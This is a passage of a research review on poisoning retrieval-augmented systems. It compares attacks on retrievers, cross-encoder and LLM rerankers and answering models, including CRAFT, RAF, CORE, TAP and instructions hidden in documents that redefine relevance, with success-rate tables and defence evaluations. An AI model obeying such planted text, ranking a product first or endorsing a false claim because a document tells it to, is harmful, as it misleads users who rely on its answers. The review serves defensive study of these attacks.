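Combining a reranker with hybrid search helped more. HR@10 was 79.2% with hybrid search alone, 73.2% with the small reranker alone and 67.3% with both. If the two stages stopped passages independently of each other, the combined figure would be

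$$84.6\%\times\frac{79.2}{84.6}\times\frac{73.2}{84.6}\approx 68.5\%$$

The measured result is close to that, so the reranker apparently removes some passages that word matching would not. The attack still changed 41.5% of answers with both in place.

### What could explain the gap

The two experiments differ in so many ways that it would be wrong to read them as estimates of the same thing.

| | PoisonedRAG, RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG tests | SilentRetrieval test |
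|---|---|---|
| Attack text | Varies; PoisonedRAG copies the question and adds a short false passage | A relevant passage with light edits and a false sentence |
| Chunking | Yes, with sizes of 128, 256 or 512 characters in the study | None; passages of about 100 tokens, plus the false sentence |
| Reranker | MonoT5 or BGE-Reranker-Base | MiniLM-L6 in the main test |
| Candidates given to the reranker | Not stated | Not stated, but more than ten |
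| Passages given to the language model | Not stated | Five |
| Success | Response matches the attacker's answer | GPT-4 judges that the answer endorses the claim |

The choice of reranker probably isn't the main reason. Both studies used a version of MonoT5, and in Qian's test it lowered HR@10 by only 16 percentage points. Nie and colleagues don't say which of their two rerankers, or which chunk size, they used for the main results.

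The attack text is the obvious explanation, and the one Nie and colleagues favour. They think rerankers prefer coherent answers, which would explain why a pure token string fails. This doesn't fit PoisonedRAG very well, because its text repeats the question and then answers it in readable prose, which is close to what a cross-encoder is trained to score highly.

Joint-GCG kept about twice as much of its success with reranking as PoisonedRAG did, even though it adds tuned tokens to a PoisonedRAG text. This is further evidence against the explanation that the reranker mainly penalises unnatural text, because the added tokens should then have made the result worse.

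Chunking may account for much of the difference. When a cut separates the question from the claim, a cross-encoder has to score fragments, neither of which gives a complete answer. This problem did not arise in SilentRetrieval because Qian's reranker received whole passages. Chunking and reranking together could also weaken the attack more than their separate effects would suggest, since the reranker may give a low score to a fragment that vector search still retrieves.

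To separate the effects of chunking and reranking, an experimenter needs four runs with the same texts: one with neither stage, one with chunking alone, one with reranking alone, and one with both. The drop from 88.2% to 13.3% comes from comparing only the first and last of these.

Nie and colleagues also tested their attack with parts of its tuning removed. The full attack tunes text for retrieval, reranking, coherence and resistance to being cut up, and its attack success rate (ASR), the share of answers that matched the attacker's, was 92.2% with GPT-4o. ASR was still 55.8% without tuning for the reranker, but only 14.2%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's, when the text was tuned for retrieval alone. This suggests that text can survive a reranker fairly often without being tuned against one, if each piece is relevant and makes sense by itself. Nie and colleagues call agreement with the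 reranker the most important component, but in their figures, removing the coherence term lowered ASR more, to 43.4%.

The unstated cutoff also affects how many attacks a reranker stops. In the SilentRetrieval test, moving from the top ten to the top five reduced the hit rate after reranking from 73.2% to 62.4%. A system that passed on only one or two chunks would presumably stop more attacks. But if a system retrieves five chunks and passes on all five, a reranker can only change their order.

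The measures of success differ as well, although this affects the starting levels more than the size of the drop. On the retriever-only system under PoisonedRAG, GPT-4o's responses contained the correct answer for 32.6% of questions and matched the attacker's for 88.2%. These add up to 120.8%, so if both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses counted as both correct and successfully attacked, perhaps because they mentioned both answers. Qian reports a similar gap between measures. SilentRetrieval's false answer appeared in 68.9% of responses, but GPT-4 judged that only 57.5% endorsed it.

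*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 ICML paper, is compatible with both results. It found that reranking "can strongly reduce" the effect of earlier attacks. It also introduced an attack that writes a convincing false document, then makes very small changes to get it past the reranker. This attack outperformed existing ones across several datasets, language models and rerankers, and could work with a single malicious document.

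The evidence suggests that a reranker is a partial defence, and how much it helps depends on the adversarial text. Qian's estimate is the cleanest: a small cross-encoder stops about a fifth of the otherwise successful attacks that use fluent, on-topic passages. The main comparison doesn't give an equally clean estimate for PoisonedRAG, and I expect its text to do better against a reranker that receives it whole.

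### Attacks aimed at the reranker itself

Researchers were attacking neural rankers directly before most work on RAG poisoning began. In these attacks, the attacker edits a document until a ranking model places it higher for a known query. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) compared six of the earlier methods with their own, CRAFT.

Attack methods have moved from editing single words to editing whole sentences. PRADA uses a proxy ranker to find important words and replaces them with near-synonyms. Brittle-BERT puts a few trigger tokens at the start of the document. PAT also adds a short trigger, but it trains a proxy to imitate the target and includes a fluency constraint. IDEM generates up to 500 sentences that link the document to the query and inserts the best one. EMPRA moves sentence embeddings towards the query and turns them back into text. AttChain has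 a language model rewrite the document in steps and checks each step against the target ranker.

CRAFT trains a language model to write the added sentence. To build the training set, Qwen3-32B reads the query and the five top-ranked documents and proposes sentences, which the program inserts at different points in the document. The cross-encoder MiniLM-L12 then ranks each version. If no version reaches the top ten, the program returns the best attempts to Qwen3, which tries again, for up to five rounds. The sentence must use at least five terms related to the query, but it must not contain the query or answer it directly.

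Bigdeli and colleagues then trained two other language models on the sentences that worked best. A second round of training used pairs of sentences for the same document, where $s^+$ reached the top ten and $s^-$ was the best one that didn't:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\log\pi(s^+\mid x)-\log\pi(s^-\mid x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a sentence, $x$ is the query, the document and the top-ranked documents, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training separates the pair. This round raised the share of documents reaching the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5% for the stronger of the two models.

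The table shows that share for 200 MS MARCO queries and documents that MiniLM-L12 originally ranked between 51st and 100th. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are also cross-encoders. Qwen3-Embedding is an embedding model, and RankZephyr is a listwise LLM reranker with about seven billion parameters.

| Attack | MiniLM-L12 (main target) | DistilRoBERTa | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
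| PRADA | 1.2% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9% | 16.1% | 18.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| PAT | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| IDEM | 32.1% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 37.1% | 42.9% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 35.1% | 34.7% | 23.2% | 15.9% |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 27.6% | 19.0% |

Attacks transfer almost completely between the three cross-encoders. Even Brittle-BERT's trigger tokens work on all of them, whereas token strings barely transfer between embedding models. Attacking these rerankers is easier than attacking embedding models because the original document stays in place and competes with 1,000 candidates instead of millions. The three cross-encoders were also trained on the same MS MARCO data, so they may share weaknesses that a commercial reranker with different training doesn't have.

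RankZephyr is much harder to influence. CRAFT kept 43% of its success against it and AttChain 46%, but Brittle-BERT kept only 5%. Readable sentences about the query evidently transfer to a different kind of reranker better than triggers do. Fluency alone isn't enough, since PAT's text is far more fluent than Brittle-BERT's but hardly works on any model.

Part of RankZephyr's resistance may come from how it processes a long list. It ranks documents in windows of 20, normally starting at the bottom of the list, and each window overlaps the next by ten. A document that starts in 72nd place must therefore rank in the top half of eight successive windows to reach the top ten.

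The choice of queries also makes a big difference. On the 200 queries of TREC DL 2019, CRAFT brought 79.5% of the same type of document into MiniLM's top ten and 41.1% into RankZephyr's. For documents that began in the last five places out of 1,000, the MS MARCO figures were 22.2% and 5.6%. The share of documents reaching the top ten is the relevant measure for RAG. The paper's own attack success rate counts any improvement in rank, so it is 88.7% for RankZephyr in the case where only 19.0% of documents reached the top ten.

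Bigdeli and colleagues examined 200 failures with the help of a language model. When the document initially ranked between 51st and 100th, the most common problem was that the new sentence repeated what the document already contained (40 cases out of 100). When the document initially ranked near the bottom, the usual problem was a mismatch in topic (67 out of 100). For example, adding a sentence about the length of a day on Venus didn't raise the rank of a page about waiting times for disability hearings. One would expect this from a model that reads the whole document alongside the query.

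These tests don't measure whether a document would get through the first search. BM25 supplies 1,000 candidates and the reranker scores them all, whereas a live system might rerank 50, so a document near the bottom of the 1,000 would probably never reach the reranker. On the other hand, CRAFT's texts are not allowed to answer the query. This makes its task harder than planting a false answer, because a text that gives a false answer can address the question directly.

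How much access the attack needs is also unclear. Bigdeli and colleagues describe the trained generator as independent of the ranker, but their procedure uses a ranker to score every version of the document and keeps the best. The transfer tests appear to reuse documents chosen with MiniLM. If so, MiniLM served as the proxy and the tests measure transfer. The results don't show how much of the success on RankZephyr came from tuning, because there was no control that used an ordinary relevant sentence.

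### Sensitivity to candidate order

A listwise LLM reranker reads the candidates as one text, so their order can affect the result even though the order carries no information about relevance. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, treated this as a possible attack. They used lists of 25 films, books or fashion products, picked an item with no sign of relevance to the user, and tried 50 random orders without changing any text.

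Their main measure counts items that normally rank outside the top five but enter it under at least one order:

$$\text{promo@}5=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\bar r_i\ge 5>r_i^{\text{adv}}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rank over the 50 orders and $r_i^{\text{adv}}$ is its best rank, both counted from zero. The table gives the results for films. nDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten on a scale from 0 to 1.

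| Reranker | promo@5 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, listwise | 12.0% | 0.829 |
| The same, trained to give consistent scores across orders | 0.7% | 0.777 |
| Listwise model designed to ignore order | 0.0% | 0.784 |
| Pointwise model | 0.0% | 0.763 |

The effect was larger for fashion and largest for books, where it reached 57% for one model. Bigger models weren't consistently safer. Telling the reranker to ignore the order left promo@5 between 12% and 13% across five prompt styles. Changing the model or its training worked, but reduced ranking quality.

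Someone who plants a document in a RAG collection can't normally use this attack, because it requires control over the order of the whole list. In most pipelines the first search sets that order, so the attacker influences only their own passage's place in it. With one random order instead of 50, promo@5 for films was only 2.3%. Coming first may not be ideal either, because irrelevant items in the film test did best when they appeared early in the list but not at the very start. The gap between the best and worst positions was about three ranks.

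Order sensitivity still makes transfer harder to predict. An attacker who tests a passage on a proxy reranker would need the right neighbouring passages in the right order to reproduce the target's ranking. It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary documents, because Zhang and colleagues tested product lists. The effect seemed stronger when the items offered less information, so it may be weaker for full passages, which offer more.

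### Instructions inside documents

A cross-encoder scores an instruction in a passage like any other text, but an LLM reranker can treat it as part of its task. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks that use such instructions, on passages that the reranker had initially rated less relevant. One replaces the ranking task with a search for a marker the attacker has placed in the passage. The other keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the best.

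The table gives success rates on TREC DL 2019, with the task-replacing version first and the redefinition second. Success means the model reverses its choice between two passages (pairwise), picks the altered passage from a small set (setwise), or puts it first in a list (listwise).

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% / 27% | 72% / 62% | 20% / 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 95% | 92% / 97% | 52% / 98% |
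| Gemma-3-12B | 99% / 92% | 96% / 91% | 45% / 96% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% / 71% | 98% / 91% | 95% / 98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 59% / 100% |

Most of these rates are far above any that CRAFT achieved, and the attack needs neither gradients nor a proxy. The redefinition is the more practical version because it doesn't depend on the reranker's output format. It put the altered passage first in at least 96% of lists for every model except the smallest.

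The study concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable, which is plausible if the weakness comes from following instructions well. The Qwen results fit that pattern, but the Gemma results are mixed. In pairwise ranking, redefining relevance worked less often on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than on the 12-billion one. The listwise figures for the larger Gemma model come from fewer than 300 cases, compared with about 4,000 for the other models. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at separating a document's content from their own instructions.

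This test gave the passages directly to the reranker, skipping retrieval. In a full pipeline, the chunk containing the instruction must first be retrieved, so it also needs text relevant to the query. The instruction can lower the chunk's similarity to the query, much as the added false sentence did in SilentRetrieval. If the chunk is long, a reranker that truncates its input may also cut off the instruction.

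## Attack success measured from the index to the final answer

An attack's success rate in a full pipeline is the product of the chances that the retriever returns the text, the reranker passes it on and the answering model acts on it. Frozen-context tests measure only the last of these.

Some of the highest published rates come from such tests. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that their attack, CORE, put a chosen product first in 80.3% of trials on four commercial models. Each model received a fixed list of ten Amazon results with the chosen product last. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes the same gap in earlier tests of malicious instructions hidden in documents. *RAG Safety* (2025), a study of systems that search a graph of linked facts, did separate the stages by measuring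 how often the system gave the false answer when it had retrieved it. The study found the search easier to corrupt than the answer.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

Yin and colleagues ran seven attacks through all three stages of a product search built on Amazon data. They used 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with a dense retriever, BGE-large. The ten best matches go to Qwen3-8B, which reranks them as a list and passes five to the final stage. There, the same model recommends three of those. In the main test, the attacker's product is the one the reranker originally ranked tenth. Without an attack, it never reaches the final stage, so the success rate starts at zero.

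The instruction override attack adds a fixed instruction to treat the product as the most relevant one. In TAP, a language model writes promotional text, receives the target model's ranking of the product, and refines its best attempts. CORE uses a similar loop of up to five rounds, with one version that writes text like a reasoned buying guide and another that writes text like a customer review. The other three attacks, STS, SRP and RAF, use gradients to tune about 30 tokens.

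Yin and colleagues tuned the gradient attacks on Qwen3-8B itself, and CORE also used that model to write and revise its texts. The experiment therefore shows how a pipeline affects an attack when the attacker has the target model, but it doesn't test transfer between models.

The table gives the share of the 200 products that got through each stage with dense retrieval.

| Attack | Retrieved (top 10) | Passed on (top 5) | Recommended (top 3) |
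|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 98.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% |
| CORE, review | 95.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| TAP | 87.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Instruction override | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| RAF | 75.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| SRP | 79.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| STS | 76.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the three shares. For TAP and instruction override they are

$$\text{TAP:}\quad 0.870\times 0.523\times 0.901=0.410$$

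$$\text{Instruction override:}\quad 0.680\times 0.375\times 0.686=0.175$$

Both attacks lose the most at the reranker. Instruction override also loses a third of its products at retrieval, and half with BM25, because the instruction weakens the match with the query. TAP and CORE produce text about the product, which still matches the query fairly well. The final success rates with BM25 were similar for most attacks, but CORE's reasoning version fell to 48.0%.

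The model has to recommend three of the five products it receives, so an average product that got that far would be recommended 60% of the time with no attack. This makes the last share for TAP less impressive than it looks. The 69% for instruction override is barely above that baseline, and these attacks mostly work by getting the product into the final five.

### When the pipeline helps the attacker

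Yin and colleagues compare the full pipeline with a frozen test, in which the altered product keeps tenth place among the candidates. Unlike the earlier frozen tests, this test includes the reranker and the cut to five. They report the score without a reranker separately, as part of an experiment on list position. The next table compares the three tests by the share of products recommended, averaged over the two retrievers.

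| Attack | Answering model only | Reranker added, retrieval frozen | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE, review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

TAP's success rate falls from 77.5% on the answering model alone to 40.3% in the full pipeline, which fits the study's conclusion that earlier protocols substantially overstate how well these attacks work. But both versions of CORE do better in the full pipeline, and instruction override does slightly better. Part of the reason is that the answering model chooses from ten products when tested alone and only five in the other tests. The pipeline also can't explain why CORE scores so far below the 80% that Jin and colleagues reported, because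 CORE gets only about 30% here before any search or reranking. The two studies used different models and prompts.

Reranking helps instruction override because it moves the product up the list. The attack was written to influence a ranking, so it has its largest effect at the reranker. The answering model tends to choose products that come early, so the higher position makes it more likely to choose this one. TAP instead gets the answering model to choose the product from tenth place, but in about 40% of cases the reranker removes the product before it reaches that model.

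In a separate comparison, Yin and colleagues report that adding the reranker raised success by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and that then cutting the list to five lowered it by 4.6 points. The 16.5-point figure may be too high. The altered product started in tenth place in the search results, so the reranker could only leave it there or move it up. Some of those products would have moved up even without the attack text, and the comparison doesn't include unaltered versions to account for this. The table above avoids this problem because the reranker had already put its products last.

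CORE's reasoning version also did better in the full pipeline than with retrieval frozen, because its text repeats the query several times, which raises its score with both retrievers. The gain is only four points for products originally ranked tenth, but larger for those ranked sixth, just below the cut. For these sixth-ranked products, with dense retrieval, the success rate rose from 55.0% to 75.5% for the reasoning version, from 56.0% to 67.5% for the review version, and from 54.5% to 57.5% for TAP. The average over all seven attacks rose from 31.4% to 34.1%, so the frozen test underestimated attack success in that setting.

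Real retrieval reduces the success of instruction override by more than the loss of unretrieved products can explain. With dense retrieval frozen, the reranker passed 73.5% of the products altered by this attack to the answering model. In a real search, 68% of the altered products survived retrieval. If the reranker had treated those the same way, 50% would have reached the answering model, but only 25.5% did. The order of the list may explain some of the difference. When Yin and colleagues moved the altered product from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input, the share that reached the reranker's top three rose from 31% to 66%. The frozen test always puts the product in tenth place, while a real search can put it anywhere.

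### Why the gradient attacks fail

Yin and colleagues say the gradient attacks collapse in the full pipeline because retrieval removes about a quarter of the products and the reranker demotes the rest. They attribute the demotion to the attacker tuning the text for the answering model's task instead of the reranker's. The attacker had the right model, so the mismatch would be in the objective.

The tuned strings hardly work on the answering model, even though it has the same weights the attacker tuned them on. The three attacks score only 0.5% to 2.5% with retrieval frozen and 1.0% to 2.2% without a reranker, so neither retrieval nor the reranker can be the main cause of their low success.

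The objective is still the likeliest explanation, but the mismatch must go further than reranking versus answering. In Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, the paper that introduced RAF, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p\left(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the product's name, and $x$ is everything the model reads, including the prompt and the other products. Minimising the loss tunes a string to make one particular response likely after one particular input. The shopping pipeline prompts the model for the three best matches with a reason for each, while the earlier studies used different wording to prompt for a ranked list of recommendations. Yin and colleagues print both prompts but don't make clear which one they used for tuning, so a mismatch between prompts is likely but not certain.

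An independent test with no retrieval stage points the same way. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, ran the same three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, tuning on the model's own weights but with each attack's original prompt. They then ranked the altered products with a different prompt and measured

$$\text{NRG}=\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

where $r$ is the product's median rank over ten random orders and $L$ is the length of the list. A value of 1 means that the product moved from last to first. The gradient attacks scored 0.013 to 0.031, and TAP, which could query the ranker with the real prompt, scored 0.179. Even a general rewrite by a language model that never saw the ranker reached 0.125.

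Nimase and colleagues also scored one set of finished SRP texts twice on the same model. The texts averaged 0.25 under the evaluation script released with SRP and 0.05 under the shared one. The two scripts differ in the wording of the query, the format of the product list, the markers around the prompt and the number of orderings tried, and nobody has tested these differences separately. A run with strings tuned on the final prompt would test this explanation directly, but there was none.

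At least one of the attacks, STS, may never have been strong. Xing and colleagues point out that the original tests of STS and SRP always put the target product last in the list. When they shuffled lists of ten products, STS left its target at an average rank between 5.6 and 6.9 on four open models, slightly worse than the average of about 5.5 expected with no attack. SRP had mixed results, and RAF did better than 5.5 every time.

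Even a perfect copy of the target's weights can therefore be a poor proxy if the attacker has the wrong prompt and competing documents. Joint-GCG had a milder form of this problem when the attacker had to guess the neighbouring documents. The problem does not directly apply to passages tuned on an embedding model, because that model encodes each passage separately, with no operator prompt for the attacker to guess.

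### Detecting the attacks that survive

Yin and colleagues also tried to detect the altered products with Prompt Guard, a small free classifier from Meta. It flagged most instruction overrides but almost none of the CORE or TAP texts. They then trained it further on altered and clean products from 104 of the queries and tested it on other queries. With equal numbers of altered and clean products, its average F1 score was 96.9%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

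In a more realistic mix with about nine clean products for each altered one, F1 fell to 81.2%, and 29% of the alarms were false. Those figures imply the detector caught roughly 95% of the attacks and flagged about 4% of clean products. If only one product in 1,000 contained an attack, the same error rates would produce around 45 false alarms for every correct one.

The training and test queries were different, but the seven attacks were the same. CORE's texts follow a template with a recurring series of headings, which is easy for a classifier to learn. The result shows that a defender with samples of an attack can recognise more of it, but provides little evidence about attacks written in a new style.

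The pipeline was also simple. It searched short product descriptions, so it did not involve chunking, and it did not rewrite queries. Its reranker saw only ten candidates. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable to injected instructions, so other models may resist them better. With 200 products per test, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

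### What a success rate can hide

Success is easy to define for a shopping assistant that must list exactly three products, but harder when the attacker wants a false answer in free text. *InceptionRAG* (2026) counts a success when the response contains the attacker's answer or a paraphrase of it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is stricter because it requires a language model to judge that the response adopts the false claim and that the system didn't give it before the attack. Its retrieval rate is looser, since it counts any injected document, even one written for a different question.

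In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from NQ and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page. Contriever retrieved five passages and Llama 3 8B generated the answers, with no reranker. They saved the answers to each question with and without the attack, then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim or only mentioned it.

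The table gives the number of answers out of 100, with no defence.

| Questions and poisoned passages for each | Contains the attacker's answer, no attack | Contains it, under attack | Contains it only under attack | Judged to endorse it, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 17 | 60 | 46 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, five | 17 | 96 | 79 | 77 |
| NQ, one | 2 | 64 | 62 | 42 |
| NQ, five | 2 | 92 | 90 | 59 |

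With one poisoned passage, the usual measure would give an attack success rate of 60% on HotpotQA. In 14 of those 60 cases, the attacker's answer already appeared without the attack. The judge found that the response endorsed the attacker's answer in only 35 cases and was unsure about another nine. On NQ, the attacker's answer appears much less often without the attack, but the difference between mentioning and endorsing it is about as large.

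The choice of measure can also reverse the verdict on a defence. A defence can stop some attacks and cause others to succeed, and its net effect is

$$N=P-J$$

where $P$ is the number of attacks it prevents and $J$ is the number of new successes it introduces. TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model reconcile the rest with what it already knows, prevented 20 successes on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage and introduced 20 others. Counted by matching words, it had no net effect.

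Dahal and Xiong read those 40 answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the new successes. In the other 14 apparent successes, the model mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected it. TrustRAG also helped when measured by the automated judge, reducing endorsements from 35 to 11. On NQ, KeywordAgg, a defence that answers from each passage separately and combines the results, did slightly better than TrustRAG under word matching (42 successful attacks to TrustRAG's 46) but much worse under the automated judge (20 to TrustRAG's seven).

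A prompt that only told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage. The study doesn't show whether TrustRAG's protection reduces accuracy on ordinary questions, because the judge gave no verdict on the correctness of 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions. When the judge did give a verdict on endorsement, it was reasonably reliable, matching human readers in 64 of 69 cases.

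Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores, with the threshold set to flag about 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one poisoned passage, but none of the 96 that used five. A single poisoned passage stands out because it matches the question unusually well compared with the four ordinary ones, but when all five retrieved passages are poisoned, their scores are similar.

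One poisoned passage is often enough to change an answer, but it works less often when ordinary passages compete with it. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 96 times, and giving the model just one of the five was enough to reproduce every success. The model had no ordinary passages to read in that test, because the poisoned ones had filled every place in the retrieved results. When the attacker added only one passage per question and ordinary passages could compete, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses.

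## Transfer to commercial models and live services

Researchers built most of the pipelines described so far from open models. When a paper calls its test realistic, the word may refer to any of three kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers put a commercial component into a laboratory pipeline, as Qian did by indexing tuned passages with embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. This shows how a text scores on a model that customers use, but the researcher still chooses the collection, the chunk size and the number of results.

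Some studies give a closed model (one whose weights are not public) a fixed list of documents and ask it to rank them or write an answer. These frozen-context tests skip the search. Tests on a live service such as ChatGPT's web search include every production stage, but researchers usually see only the answer and its cited pages, so they can't tell which stage stopped a text that failed.

### A closed model as the reranker

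Xing and colleagues tested directly whether tuned text transfers to a closed reranker. Their attack, RAF, adds tokens one at a time, weighing how much each helps the product's rank against how natural it sounds, so the result reads roughly like advertising copy.

They tuned texts for cameras on Llama 3.1 8B and tested the same texts on four other models. The table shows the altered product's average rank in shuffled lists, where 1 is first place. Xing and colleagues put the average rank without an attack at about 5.5. SRP is the older gradient attack that also appeared in the shopping test.

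| Reranker | RAF, tuned on Llama | RAF, tuned on this reranker | SRP, tuned on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (proxy) | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.49 | 2.54 | 5.78 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.92 | 3.82 | 6.71 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.32 | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | – | 5.95 |

RAF transferred well between the open models. On Vicuna, text tuned on Llama did better than text tuned on Vicuna, so the effect can't depend much on one model's exact weights. The tuning still matters. In a separate test on Llama with all product categories, text chosen only for readability gave products an average rank of 5.81, compared with 3.69 for the full method. The search seems to find claims that raise a product's rank on small models in general. In one published example, the text credits a book with a major literary prize.

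On GPT-5.1, the average rank under attack was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 assumed without an attack. Xing and colleagues write that they "do not claim that RAF reliably compromises closed-source rerankers", but they do see partial effectiveness. The evidence for even partial effectiveness is weak, because RAF did only a little better than SRP, which may not have worked at all. The average without an attack could be above 5.5, since one example in the paper has a rank of 11, but the study reports no GPT-5.1 ranks for unaltered products.

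GPT-5.1 is also much larger than the open models, which all have seven or eight billion parameters. The attack may have failed because of the model's size or training rather than because its weights were hidden. Testing the attack on a large open model would help separate these explanations.

### A closed model as the answer writer

In the Joint-GCG study, Wang and colleagues tested whether texts tuned on one answering model also worked on another. They used BGE as the retriever throughout and took the questions from MS MARCO. They measured attack success rate (ASR), the share of responses that contain the attacker's answer.

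| Answering model | No tuned tokens | Tuned on the other open model | Tuned on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 41% | 87% |
| Qwen2 7B | 27% | 41% | 92% |

Most of the 41% was there before tuning, so it overstates the transfer. Only 18% of the possible gain carried over to Llama 3, and 22% to Qwen2.

Even that may overstate the transfer between answering models. Joint-GCG also tunes the text for the retriever, which stayed the same, and that had raised BGE's retrieval rate from 70% to 99%. Dividing ASR by the retrieval rate gives a rough success rate per retrieved text:

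$$\text{Llama 3:}\quad \frac{31}{70}=44\%\ \to\ \frac{41}{99}=41\%\qquad\qquad \text{Qwen2:}\quad \frac{27}{70}=39\%\ \to\ \frac{41}{99}=41\%$$

Once retrieved, the tuned text changed the answer about as often as the untuned text did. Better retrieval could therefore explain the whole gain, and the part of the tuning aimed at the answering model may not have transferred at all.

The same texts raised ASR on GPT-4o by only two percentage points, meaning the attack succeeded on about two more of the 100 questions. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present this as evidence that the attack extends to commercial models.

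Readable false claims transfer better. *Confundo* reports an attack success rate between 86% and 92% on several answering models that its text generator was not trained against, including a DeepSeek model and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping a model's weights private evidently doesn't protect it from a short passage that clearly states a false answer.

Thornton compared five answering models using the two-document attack from the hybrid search tests. Each model received five ordinary documents plus the two attack documents, so the test did not include retrieval. An attack counted as successful if pattern matching and word overlap indicated that the response contained the planted instructions. GPT-4o-mini separately judged whether each response was a safety violation.

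| Answering model | Attack success, 15 scenarios | Judged a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 4 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The gap between GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 is seven scenarios out of 15, which is probably too large to be chance. The other four models are within two scenarios of one another. GPT-5.3 ran at a higher temperature than the rest, which makes responses more random.

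Claude's two figures are hard to reconcile if both measure harm. Thornton attributes the difference to Claude acknowledging the planted text without giving usable instructions. If so, the 60% probably includes responses that only mention the attack, which is the same problem Dahal and Xiong found with word matching.

These results provide little evidence about transfer from a proxy, because Thornton tuned the documents for an embedding model, not an answering model. They also concern instructions for tasks such as bypassing a login, which safety training teaches models to refuse. A false date or a flattering product claim wouldn't necessarily trigger the same refusal.

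### Replaying web results

Some researchers get closer to the conditions of a live service by saving real search results, altering one page and giving the results to a closed model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) does this through a mock search interface, which keeps the attack pages off the public web. Only the altered page differs between runs, so any change in the answer must come from that page or from randomness in the model.

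*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) applied the method to product recommendations by Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models. An attacking model wrote text for a page, a judge assessed the result, and the attacker tried again. The chosen product reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. When the successful texts were replayed in new sessions, the product kept first place about 80% of the time. On average, plain claims raised products further than instructions to the model.

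The attacker in that study could test each text on the target model, so the 50% isn't a transfer rate. Texts did transfer between the two models to some extent, but better in one direction than the other. The study doesn't claim that its replay behaves like live search. The altered page always keeps its place in the replayed results, as in the frozen tests of shopping assistants.

### Live tests with little or no competition

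Two studies tested live services in 2024. In one, *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer and colleagues generated texts with the tree search that Yin and colleagues later tested as TAP, and reported that the texts also worked on Perplexity, an AI search service. This is the live test closest to a proxy attack, although the search used a model's rankings, not its gradients.

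In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) promoted products on Bing and Perplexity with specially written web pages. Some pages contained instructions to the model, while others only made claims. A page did well if its wording closely matched the user's request. For example, someone who searches for the best and cheapest smartphone is likely to get a recommendation for a site that claims to sell it, even if the claim is false. Matching the request in this way needs no proxy model, like copying the question in PoisonedRAG.

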